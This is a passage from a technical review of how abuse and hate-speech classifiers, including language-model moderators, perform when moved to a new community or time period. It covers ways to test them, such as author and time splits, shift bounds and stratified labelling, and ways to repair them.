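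Labels from the test dataset raised scores by about 5 points on the five tasks in the table, and by about 18 points on the other 12, which mostly use finer categories. This suggests that the models could recognise abuse but lacked each dataset's definitions of its categories. For instance, three datasets have labels for whether abuse is targeted. In HatEval19's training data, 51% of the abuse is labelled as targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two. On the HatEval19 task that includes this distinction, HIPPO scored 0.29 without the dataset and 0.80 with it. The prompts included only the category names, so adding definitions might have closed part of the gap.

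Heavy training also generally made the full HIPPO worse than the original Qwen3 at classifying text in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset did better than the full HIPPO.

### Embeddings from larger models

Developers can also use a language model as the base of an ordinary classifier. Recent embedding models turn text into numbers, as BERT does, but are much larger. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, used several of them to detect hate that contains no slurs. They put a small classifier on top of each embedding model, trained both on in-community data (tweets from accounts of American extremist groups), and tested the result on three other datasets. The best model was NV-Embed, with 7 billion parameters. The table gives macro F1.

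| Test data | Best earlier method, trained on extremists' tweets | NV-Embed, trained on extremists' tweets | NV-Embed, trained on the test dataset's own texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other tweets by the same groups | 0.81 | 0.81 | (the same) |
| Reddit and Twitter posts (SBIC) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Posts written to fool a detector (DynaHate) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Machine-written statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

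Testing only on the source data would have missed most of the improvement over earlier methods, which was almost zero there but 9 to 20 points on other datasets. On ToxiGen, NV-Embed did nearly as well as if it had been trained on that dataset, but on DynaHate it was still 18 points short of that standard. Some of the remaining gap may come from concept shift, since SBIC's labels mark offensive posts and the training labels marked only implicit hate.

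Larger embedding models transferred better, but size alone didn't ensure good transfer. Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model about the same size as NV-Embed, did worse than the earlier methods on two of the three new datasets after training on the same tweets, though with different settings.

Cheremetiev and colleagues found that NV-Embed transferred better when they trained the whole model on extremists' tweets than when they trained only the small classifier and left NV-Embed unchanged. The version with only the classifier trained scored 0.66 on DynaHate and 0.77 on ToxiGen. The fully trained model still relied on some shortcuts and tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful.

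### Clear and disputed removals

Alipour and colleagues used their moderation logs to compare cases that moderators agreed on with cases that they disputed. They sampled 1,000 cases from each of 24 subreddits, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. Six language models received each comment along with its subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to either approve or remove it. They scored the models by macro F1, counting the last decision in the log as correct.

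| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

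The models did worse on disputes between humans than on decisions that humans agreed on. Disputes involving a bot were easier, probably because in many of them a word filter had removed a harmless comment and a human restored it.

The mix of outcomes may explain part of this pattern. Disputes with a bot mostly end in approval, so if the whole sample is balanced between approvals and removals, disputes between humans probably mostly end in removal. A model that tends to approve comments would score badly on disputes between humans, even if they were no harder to judge.

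On undisputed human decisions, all six models scored about 0.6, from the one with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-5 mini. Guessing would score at most 0.5. If the models' ability were the main limit, the larger ones should have done better. More likely, the comment and the rules often don't contain the reason for the decision. Almost 40% of comments were in the log because moderators were reviewing a whole thread, which the models didn't see.

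Alipour and colleagues also estimated how much each comment reveals about the decision:

information = log₂ P(decision | comment) − log₂ P(decision)

The first probability comes from RoBERTa, a 2019 model that the researchers trained on other cases. One removed comment, which ended "it was a good experiment", scored −2.9, meaning that RoBERTa assigned removal a probability of only about 7%. Disputes between humans scored lower than undisputed human decisions. The researchers conclude that these cases are intrinsically hard and that better models may not be enough. But the score reflects only what RoBERTa could learn from the comment alone, and a model given the thread might classify the same case easily.

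By one estimate, Llama 70B matched a typical moderator's decision on whether to remove a disputed comment about 53% of the time. This figure is little evidence of Llama's ability, because when one moderator removes a comment and another restores it, any answer matches exactly one of them.

### What the prompt changes

Describing the community helps only a little in most of these tests. In *VASTU*, the subreddit's name and description raised GPT-4o's AUC from 0.58 to 0.61, and the comment being replied to raised it to 0.62. The trained Gemma model gained only 0.01 from the description, probably because its training had already covered the subreddits, but it gained a further 0.05 from the earlier comment.

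Extra context sometimes changes how often a model flags posts more than how well it tells violations from other posts. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their prompts about slurs, which raised the F1 of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered that of Llama 3 and WildChat. The F1 of the moderation model ShieldGemma rose most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Since 59% of the posts were reclaimed, a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have had an F1 of 0.74. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, adding past decisions as context often changed how many posts one of the two models flagged without making it better at separating violations from other posts.

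Large language models may also flag language that a community's rules allow. *GMP* (2026) gave models different rules for different settings, including an esports chat where insults are allowed. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the rules for shopping reviews and 0.51 under the esports rules. *GMP* suggests that safety training makes models react to offensive words regardless of the rules. However, precision would also fall if allowing insults left fewer violations to find.

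The wording of the prompt matters most for small models. Alipour and colleagues tried eleven prompts on their four open models. The standard deviation of macro F1 across prompts was 0.073 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.032 for the 32-billion-parameter one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of eleven prompts would typically beat the average by 0.12 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger. A gain of 0.12 is larger than the gap between guessing and the best score in the table. But picking the best prompt this way requires labelled posts from the target community, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

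### Tests of newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of a 2025 model. A few tests have used larger, newer ones.

*PluRule*, by Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, pairs each of 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits with an acceptable comment from the same discussion. The model has to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer that no rule was broken. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time, while always answering "no rule broken" would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 may be stronger than the 8-point difference suggests, because the constant answer never finds a violation. A model that named the right rule for 40% of the violations and cleared 76% of the acceptable comments would also score 58%. Larger models and more context helped only slightly. Rules that many communities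 share, such as those on civility, were easier to apply.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests whether a model updates its decision about a post with an image when the stated audience or purpose changes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each correctly judged more than 59% of the permitted versions and more than 59% of the forbidden ones. The small model InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 99.5% of the forbidden versions but only 22.4% of the permitted ones, so it mostly forbade posts regardless of the audience. Small models' failures are thus a poor guide to how large models will perform. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how well those models would judge posts from an unfamiliar community.

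## How can a classifier be tested for a change of audience before it is used?

A published benchmark score is only a rough guide to how a classifier will do with a new audience, so developers have to run their own tests. The easiest tests need only the labelled posts that developers already have. Others need unlabelled posts from the new audience, and the most informative need new labels. It makes sense to run them in that order, since a classifier that fails an early test may not be worth testing further.

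### Splitting by community and author

Developers with posts from several communities can train a classifier on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each community. The lowest score deserves more attention than the average because the posts the classifier will be used on may resemble the worst case. Even if the lowest score is good, the test can miss a drop in performance that occurs only when people write for everybody, because members of each community still write mostly for each other.

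When all the data comes from one forum, there is no second forum to hold out for testing. For hate speech detectors, *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) instead uses a model's internal representations of the posts to build a test set unlike the training set. Scores fell on these splits, but the test posts still came from the same source as the training posts.

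Developers should also put all of an author's posts in either the training set or the test set. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two hate speech detectors with published F1 scores above 0.9. Both used a popular set of about 16,000 tweets collected by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, in which two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets.

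| Test (macro F1) | First detector | Second detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original procedure | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Without leaks from the test tweets | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Only authors absent from training | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| A different collection of tweets | 0.475 | 0.472 |

The leaks were ordinary mistakes. The first detector's developers had used the test tweets to learn its features, and the second's had copied the hateful tweets several times before splitting the data, so the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. The next drop in score is mostly explained by the overlap in authors between those sets. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that only recognised the two prolific authors would reach an F1 of 0.87. On unseen authors, the detectors found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets. This test is harsh because only eight people had written all the racist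 tweets, which left little variety to learn from. Still, its result was much closer than the random split's to the score on a different collection.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning whole units, such as authors, to one side of the data split with a fixed function of their identifier. A random shuffle can move authors across the split when the dataset grows, even with the same random seed.

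### Splitting by time

Developers can see how quickly a classifier goes out of date by training it on older posts and testing it on newer ones. Zhang and Li did this for three tasks besides the COVID-19 one. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT model trained on the earliest tweets and tested on other tweets from the same period and on tweets from four later periods.

| Task | Same period | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
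| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stance on COVID-19 topics | 90% | 83% | 84% | 83% | 78% |
| Fake news | 63% | 62% | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Hate speech | 68% | 78% | 77% | 65% | 61% |
| Predicting a tweet's hashtag | 77% | 60% | 61% | 65% | 65% |

Zhang and Li conclude that accuracy gets worse over time on all kinds of tasks. That fits the first row well, but fake news accuracy barely changed, hate speech accuracy rose before it fell, and hashtag accuracy dropped immediately and then partly recovered. So a developer can't measure the loss over six months and assume it will be the same over the next six.

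Later studies also found that the effect of training only on older text varies widely between tasks and datasets. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared models trained only on earlier tweets with models trained on the same number of tweets, including some from the test period. Across ten models, using only earlier tweets lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points for hate speech and 0.8 for topics, but didn't lower them for sentiment. Models whose general training had included text from the test period weren't consistently less affected.

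Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random and chronological splits on five datasets, keeping the share of abusive posts the same in both. The chronological split lowered the macro F1 of the fine-tuned BERT-type models by 16.9 points on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, by 9.7 on an Italian dataset and by less than one on the other three. One of those three covered only ten days, but another covered eight years. A prompted model with no training on the task scored 7.2 points higher on the chronological test set of Waseem and Hovy's tweets than on the random one, so the later tweets were not harder in themselves.

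The largest of these losses may not be entirely due to time. Ushio and Camacho-Collados also used Waseem and Hovy's tweets as their hate speech data. Because so few people wrote the hateful tweets, splitting them by date can also change which authors appear in the training and test sets. The split changes which events the tweets discuss, too. The test tweets came from eleven days in March 2015, and some that the models classified correctly only after training on tweets from those days were insults aimed at contestants on an Australian cooking show.

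Near-identical posts can also inflate a classifier's score on a random split. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023) found that random splits put similar or identical tweets in both the training and test sets, because people post near-copies at about the same time. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) found that random splits overestimated performance on all four rumour datasets it examined.

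A change in prevalence can make a classifier look out of date. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) prompted 20 models to find hate in Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on the others, which the researchers attribute to changing language. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But the scores of one small model, which apparently labelled every post harmless, imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. This alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64 if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, so most of its decline can be explained without a change in language. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting recall and the false positive rate for each period.

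A single test can check a classifier on both new authors and a later period. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) trained on 3,343 users whose first observed post came before 2022 and tested on 2,994 whose first came later.

### How different are the two kinds of posts?

Unlabelled posts from the target are usually easy to collect. A developer can mix equal numbers of source and target posts, train a second classifier to guess which is which, and measure its error e on posts it hasn't seen. A common conversion turns the error into a distance:

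distance = 2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 if the second classifier can only guess (e = 0.5), 1.6 if its error is 10%, and 2 if it never makes a mistake.

A large difference between training and test data doesn't have to mean a large drop in accuracy. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, studied a dataset with 1.6 million training tweets, labelled by their emoticons, and 359 test tweets, labelled by hand. They reduced each language model's representation of the tweets to two dimensions and plotted it. For five of the six models, the plots visibly separated the two sets. Yet GPT-2, a model from 2019, trained on the emoticon labels, classified 84.1% of the hand-labelled tweets correctly. Training only its last layer on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets gave 86.3% on the remaining 59, so the obvious shift reduced accuracy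 only slightly.

The distance can be misleading because the second classifier uses whatever separates the two sources, such as length, links or place names. The original classifier may ignore all of these. It is therefore worth checking the features that do matter to it. For a simple classifier, the effect of a feature's changing frequency on the average score is:

change in average score = (score when present − score when absent) × (rate in target − rate in source)

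In the earlier invented example, the marker word added 1.79 to a post's score and its absence subtracted 0.31. The marker appeared in 17.5% of all forum posts and 5.5% of the mixed-audience posts, and this difference lowers the average score by 2.10 × 0.12, or about 0.25. A developer can rank all features by how much they shift the average score, then read some posts that contain the top-ranked ones.

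The same ranking can expose shortcuts within the source data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a creative-writing dataset whose developers balanced text length and removed duplicates but missed a standard message from a moderation bot. A table of the three-word phrases that best separated the classes would have revealed it at once.

But this check can't detect a reversal. When group B quoted the marker to mock group A, the unlabelled posts would show only that the word had become about half as common.

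### Why unlabelled posts can't rule out concept shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on a classifier's error on the target. Without the terms for finite samples, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The distance here is twice the largest gap, for any pair of classifiers of the chosen type, between how often they disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The second classifier's error only roughly approximates this distance. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that type could reach. It is small if one classifier could do well on both.

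The limit is often too loose to be useful as a number. With a source error of 10% and a distance of 1.6, the first two terms already total 90%. The limit is useful because it separates what developers can measure from what they can't. They can measure the first term with labelled source posts and estimate the second with unlabelled posts from both communities, but λ depends on target labels.

Suppose the target posts have exactly the same distribution as the source posts, so the distance is 0, and a classifier has a source error of 10%. If the labels follow the same rule, its target error is also 10%. In the extreme case where every target label is reversed, which Michel mentions as one that no method could handle, its target error is 90%. Any classifier's source and target errors then add up to 1, so λ is 1. The unlabelled posts would not show the reversal, because their distribution is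 the same in either case.

Collecting more posts from the source forum doesn't correct for a change of audience. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a limit on error with separate terms for learning from a finite sample, covariate shift and concept shift. More forum posts shrink only the finite-sample term.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled target data. The simplest uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate, which fails badly if the classifier is overconfident, as Pall and Yadav's models were on Twitter.

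Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

1. Measure accuracy on held-out source posts, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence that 90% of those posts exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count the target posts above 0.7. If 78% of them are, the estimated accuracy on the target is 78%.

This estimate can be accurate even if the classifier is overconfident, as long as the same threshold works in both places. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, the estimate was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity, it was off by about 7 points, compared with 11 to 17 for the other methods. Some of the worst results came from image datasets whose target data contained new varieties of familiar categories, where the best version of the method was off by 7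 to 18 points. A new community may be more like those image datasets than like a new batch of reviewers.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. In an invented example, a classifier flags every post that contains a certain word, which appears in 60% of abusive posts and 10% of harmless ones. Half the posts in the source are abusive, so 35% contain the word and the classifier is right 75% of the time. In the target, only 15% of posts contain the word.

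| Assumption about the target | Share of posts that are abusive | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift: posts with the word are as likely to be abusive as before | 39% | 72% |
| Prevalence shift: abusive and harmless posts look the same as before | 10% | 87% |

The unlabelled posts give no reason to prefer either row. Concept shift is a worse problem, because the classifier gives a text the same confidence even when its meaning has changed. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to investigate before using the classifier, but a high estimate isn't enough to justify using it.

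### Labelling a random sample

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers that output a set of possible labels. When both the texts and their labels shift, developers have to either measure how often the set contains the right label for texts from the new audience or justify a further assumption.

A modest random sample from the target is often enough to measure accuracy. With n labelled posts and a measured accuracy p, the 95% interval is approximately:

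p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a classifier is right on 80% of 200 labelled posts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. The typical error is a little over 2 points, so an estimate from 200 labels would usually be much more accurate than the confidence threshold's estimate on CivilComments. Halving the interval takes 800 posts.

The labels have to measure what the developer wants the classifier to predict. If it predicts how people vote, asking the people who wrote the posts is much better than having annotators infer their votes from the text. If it predicts whether a post breaks a community's rules, that community's moderators should label the posts.

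Rare classes need far more labels. At HateDay's average prevalence of 0.7%, a developer has to label about 14,300 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. Even then, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

Sampling by score reduces the work. The developer sorts the target posts into bands by the classifier's score, labels a random sample from each band, and gives each labelled post a weight equal to the number of posts it represents:

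weight = posts in the band / labelled posts in the band

Here is an invented case with a million posts, 7,000 of them hateful. The classifier flags the top band.

| Band | Posts | Hateful posts | Labelled | Hateful among those labelled | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of scores | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 30 | 90 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | 900 |

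The 3,000 labeled posts include about 331 hateful ones, while a simple random sample of that size would contain about 21. Without the weights, the estimated recall would be 91%, because the classifier flagged 300 of the 331. Its true recall is 43%, since it flags 3,000 of all 7,000 hateful posts. With the weights, the estimate is 45% if the sample from the bottom band contains one hateful post and 40% if it contains two.

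A single post in the bottom band therefore moves the estimate by 5 points, so that band needs the most labels. The best division of labels for estimating the total number of hateful posts gives each band a number proportional to its size multiplied by √[p(1 − p)], where p is now the hateful share within the band. Here that means about 250, 850 and 1,900 labels, which together would estimate the total as precisely as about 7,100 labels on a simple random sample. Because the developer doesn't know the shares in advance, they have to estimate them from a small first round of labelling.

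Precision takes far fewer labels to measure than recall, because it depends only on posts the classifier flagged. About 330 labels in the top band would yield 100 hateful posts. But a developer who labels only flagged posts will miss hate expressed in words the classifier doesn't recognise, which is likely to be a large part of the problem with a new audience.

### Hand-written cases

A random sample may contain too few examples of a particular problem, such as reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse. Developers can write such cases themselves. HateCheck is the best-known set for hate speech, with about 3,700 short texts. Some differ only in the group they mention, so a detector that flags one but not another is clearly faulty.

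HateCheck still exposes faults in recent models, including the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested. But a good score doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, and the detectors in HateDay did far worse on random tweets, partly because hate is rarer there. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared how 20 models ranked on HateCheck and on the Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and found a rank correlation of −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.59 to 0.13. They interpret this as a mismatch between fixed tests and changing language. With so few models, the result doesn't establish a negative relationship, but it makes a strong positive one unlikely.

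The same study took 341 pairs of sentences in which a new word had replaced an older one without changing the meaning, and counted how often a model labelled the two sentences differently. Six of the 20 models did so in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective. A developer could easily repeat the test with pairs that use the target audience's vocabulary. The rate needs an accuracy figure beside it, since a model that gives every text the same label would have a rate of zero. Hand-written cases also can't show how often a fault will matter in practice, because their author decided how many of each kind to include.

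### Results for each group

An overall score can hide a group for which the classifier hardly works. CivilComments is part of WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts. The usual measure there is worst-group accuracy, where a group consists of the toxic, or the harmless, comments that mention a certain identity, such as Muslims or women:

worst-group accuracy = lowest value, over all groups, of (correctly labelled posts in the group / posts in the group)

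A classifier's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on harmless texts. In tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. Its accuracy was around 50% on all 400 texts but at most 7.5% on the harmless ones.

The lowest accuracy across groups is an unreliable measure when the sample from each group is small. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of 16 groups, and the developer labels 100 posts from each. The lowest of the 16 results would be about 73% on average, purely by chance. The developer should label a fresh sample from the lowest-scoring group before concluding that the classifier is less accurate there.

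These groups are also defined by who a post mentions, not who wrote it. A classifier can classify posts about Black people accurately and still flag too many posts written in African American English. Testing for this requires posts by people known to speak the dialect, or a dialect classifier, which may itself fail on the new audience.

### A test plan for one classifier

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on five hobby forums to find abusive posts. A local newspaper wants to use it on its public comment pages, which receive 100,000 comments a month. Moderators will read the comments it flags and have time for 4,000. These figures are invented.

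Before testing, the newspaper sets three conditions. At least a quarter of the flagged comments must be abusive, and the classifier must find at least 60% of all abusive comments. It also must not flag harmless comments about immigrants more than twice as often as harmless comments in general. For each condition, the newspaper will approve the classifier if the whole 95% interval meets it, stop if the whole interval fails it, and label more comments if the interval includes the limit.

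| Test | Result | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of the forum posts | AUC 0.93 | Keeps it only for comparison |
| One forum left out at a time, with new authors and later posts | AUC 0.84 to 0.89 on four forums, 0.75 on the fifth | Reads the errors on the fifth and continues |
| Second classifier, forums against newspaper | Error 8%, distance 1.68 | Finds that it relies mostly on street names and politicians, which the abuse classifier ignores |
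| Influential features | 12 of the 50 most influential words almost absent from the newspaper | Expects lower recall |
| Confidence threshold | Estimated accuracy 94% | Disregards it, since most comments are harmless and flagging nothing might score higher |
| Hand-written cases | Misses most insults that contain no swearing | Adds examples of these to the annotators' instructions |

These results are inconclusive, so the developer sets the threshold to flag 4,000 of a month's comments and pays for 3,000 labels. Annotators read 400 of the flagged comments and find that 120 are abusive. Precision is 30%, with an interval from 25.5% to 34.5%, which meets the first condition.

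They also read 2,600 of the 96,000 comments that the classifier passed, and find 39 abusive ones, or 1.5%. The month therefore contains about 1,200 abusive comments that the classifier flagged and 1,440 that it missed. The classifier's recall is 1,200 out of 2,640, or 45%, with an interval from about 37% to 54%. The whole interval is below 60%, so the newspaper doesn't use the classifier. A lower threshold would raise recall, but it would also flag more comments, and the moderators have no time to read them.

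The classifier would also have failed the third condition. It flags about 2.9% of harmless comments overall, but in an extra sample of 300 harmless comments about immigrants, it flags 36, or 12%. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for that 12%, about 8%, is more than twice the overall rate.

The developer can use the labelled comments to improve the classifier, but will then need a fresh sample to test the new version.

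## Which repairs work, and how many new labels do they need?

The developer of the newspaper's classifier now has 3,300 labelled comments and could train on them. If only the share of abusive comments had changed, a formula would correct the scores without these labels. But if the newspaper defines abuse differently from the hobby forums, unlabelled comments alone won't be enough.

| Repair | Shift it can address | What it needs from the target |
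| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting scores for class proportions | Prevalence shift | An estimate of each class's share |
| Reweighting source posts | Covariate shift | Unlabelled posts |
| Further pretraining | Covariate shift, mainly unfamiliar words | Unlabelled posts |
| Domain-adversarial training | Covariate shift | Unlabelled posts |
| Pooling several sources | Covariate shift, and shortcuts peculiar to one source | Nothing |
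| Training for the worst group | A change in the mix of groups | Nothing, but source posts need group labels |
| Labels from a language model | Covariate shift, and concept shift if the model's standard is close to the target's | Unlabelled posts |
| New human labels | Any, including concept shift | Labelled posts |

### Correcting the proportions

The correction for pure prevalence shift is:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of the class in the target / odds of the class in the source)

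*RLSbench* (2023), a large study of adaptation when class proportions change, found that adjusting for prevalence consistently improved results. With two classes, the adjustment doesn't change how posts are ranked, so it can't raise AUC.

Changing the class proportions in the training data also trades one error for another. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained BERT on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested it on tweets. It caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. With more harmless comments in the training data, the classifier flagged fewer harmless tweets but missed more tweets of every harmful kind. Macro F1 barely changed, at 0.896 with equal classes and 0.899 with about ten harmless comments for each toxic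 one.

For covariate shift, developers can give more weight to source posts that resemble the target. The second classifier from the previous section, which guesses where a post came from, supplies the weights:

weight of a source post = c / (1 − c)

Each source post gets a weight of c / (1 − c), where c is the estimated probability that the post came from the target. A post with c = 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with c = 0.1 gets a weight of 1/9. This weighting fails when few source posts resemble the target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts get a weight of 80 and the rest get 0.2. The classifier then learns from the equivalent of about 156 posts, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

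Dropping irrelevant topics from the training data is a cruder version of the same idea. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics and found that 54% were about matters such as editing and deleting articles. Removing the harmless comments on those topics raised the share caught by two to five percentage points for every kind of harmful tweet, without more false alarms. Removing all comments on those topics, which doesn't require labels, helped slightly with three kinds but lowered the share of racist tweets caught from 35% to 32%. Either way, the classifier still missed at least 70% of the sexist tweets, partly because the Twitter labels also covered unjustified criticism of a minority, which need not be rude.

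### Learning from unlabelled target posts

In further pretraining, a program hides some of the words in unlabelled target posts and trains a language model to fill them in. The model then learns the task from labelled source posts. *UDALM* (2021) continues the fill-in training during this second step so that the model doesn't lose what it learned about the target's language. According to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021), HateBERT, which was further pretrained on text from banned Reddit communities, beat ordinary BERT on three abuse datasets.

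Domain-adversarial training, which *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes as widely used, tries to remove the differences between source and target. While one part of the model learns the labels, another tries to tell source posts from target posts, and training adjusts the shared representation to minimise:

label error on source posts − weight × error in telling source from target

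Making source and target representations more alike reduces the measurable distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error, but it can increase the part of the bound that depends on target labels. Suppose 40% of source posts and 0.7% of target posts are hateful. If training makes the two sets of representations identical, a classifier that flags 40% of source posts also flags 40% of target posts, and at most one in 57 of those flagged target posts is hateful.

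Two studies each tested several methods on six transfers. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) used three hate speech datasets and reported macro F1. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) also used three hate speech datasets, some of which were in the first study, and reported AUC.

| Method | Bose and colleagues, macro F1 | Shubeli and colleagues, AUC |
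| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0.573 | 0.672 |
| Further pretraining | 0.581 | 0.711 |
| UDALM | not tested | 0.715 |
| Domain-adversarial training of BERT | 0.552 | not tested |
| Further pretraining plus a penalty on misleading words | 0.608 | not tested |
| Three classifiers that label posts for each other | not tested | 0.703 |
| Pooling the two datasets other than the target | not tested | 0.731 |

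The individual results behind the averages were erratic. Adversarial training raised one of the six F1 scores from 0.467 to 0.530 and lowered another from 0.633 to 0.539. Further pretraining raised one AUC from 0.703 to 0.825 and another only from 0.612 to 0.617. About half the gain from the three classifiers came from averaging their scores.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) also found that many methods did no better than ordinary training, and that further pretraining didn't help on online comments or product reviews. Its text tests covered particular groups of people within one source, so there may have been little new vocabulary to learn.

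The penalty in the table targets words that cause errors in the new setting, such as "women" in "Women are goddesses", which a classifier had labelled hateful. Finding those words took about 1,000 labelled target posts. Developers with that many labels should probably train on them. In the other study, training on 1,000 target labels raised AUC from 0.672 to 0.852. That is a much larger improvement than the penalty produced, though the two studies used different measures and data.

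### More sources and more groups

Pooling training data from several sources makes a shortcut less useful if the shortcut works in only one of them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, combined 13 Twitter datasets. Their best model had an average macro F1 of 0.707 when trained on the whole pool and 0.610 when trained on the best single dataset. When trained on a pooled sample the same size as that dataset, it still scored 0.640. These scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar sources, because the pool included training posts from every dataset in the test. Their independent test set had only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, labeled by one annotator.

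Shubeli and colleagues left the target out of the pool and still gained 0.059 in AUC. The gain was 0.053 when they cut the pool to the size of the largest single source, so variety mattered more than volume. Pooling can also hurt performance, as it did when Yan and colleagues added congressional speeches to news articles.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group with 2% of the posts has little effect on the result. Worst-group training instead minimises the error in the worst group by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. It protects only groups that the developer has labelled and that appear in the source data.

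Adding training examples about only the group a classifier handles poorly may work less well than adding examples about many groups. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked 12 groups for which a small language model detected hate poorly, with an average F1 of 0.281. Training on roughly 2,000 examples about the group in question raised this to 0.556, and training on 67,000 examples about 34 groups raised it to 0.799. The larger training set could explain much of that difference. But in a separate test with 10,000 examples from one text generator, increasing the number of groups from five to 34 raised F1 from 0.691 to 0.758.

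### Machine-written training posts

Language models had written all of those examples, and six automatic systems had voted on the labels. A small classifier trained on them averaged an F1 of 0.775 on four outside benchmarks, close to the 0.785 of a model trained on 13 human-labelled datasets. Machines had also written one of the benchmarks. On the three written by humans, the small classifier averaged 0.737 and the model trained on human labels averaged 0.771. The latter is probably the model that Antypas and Camacho-Collados released, which would give it an advantage on those three benchmarks because their pool includes tweets from all of them.

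Synthetic posts look most useful for new subjects. Zhang and colleagues used 540 examples about topics such as mask rules and the Capitol riot to raise one model's F1 on hate about those topics from 0.610 to 0.767. *ToxiGAN* (2026) concludes that guided synthetic samples can be as effective as real labelled ones when labels are scarce.

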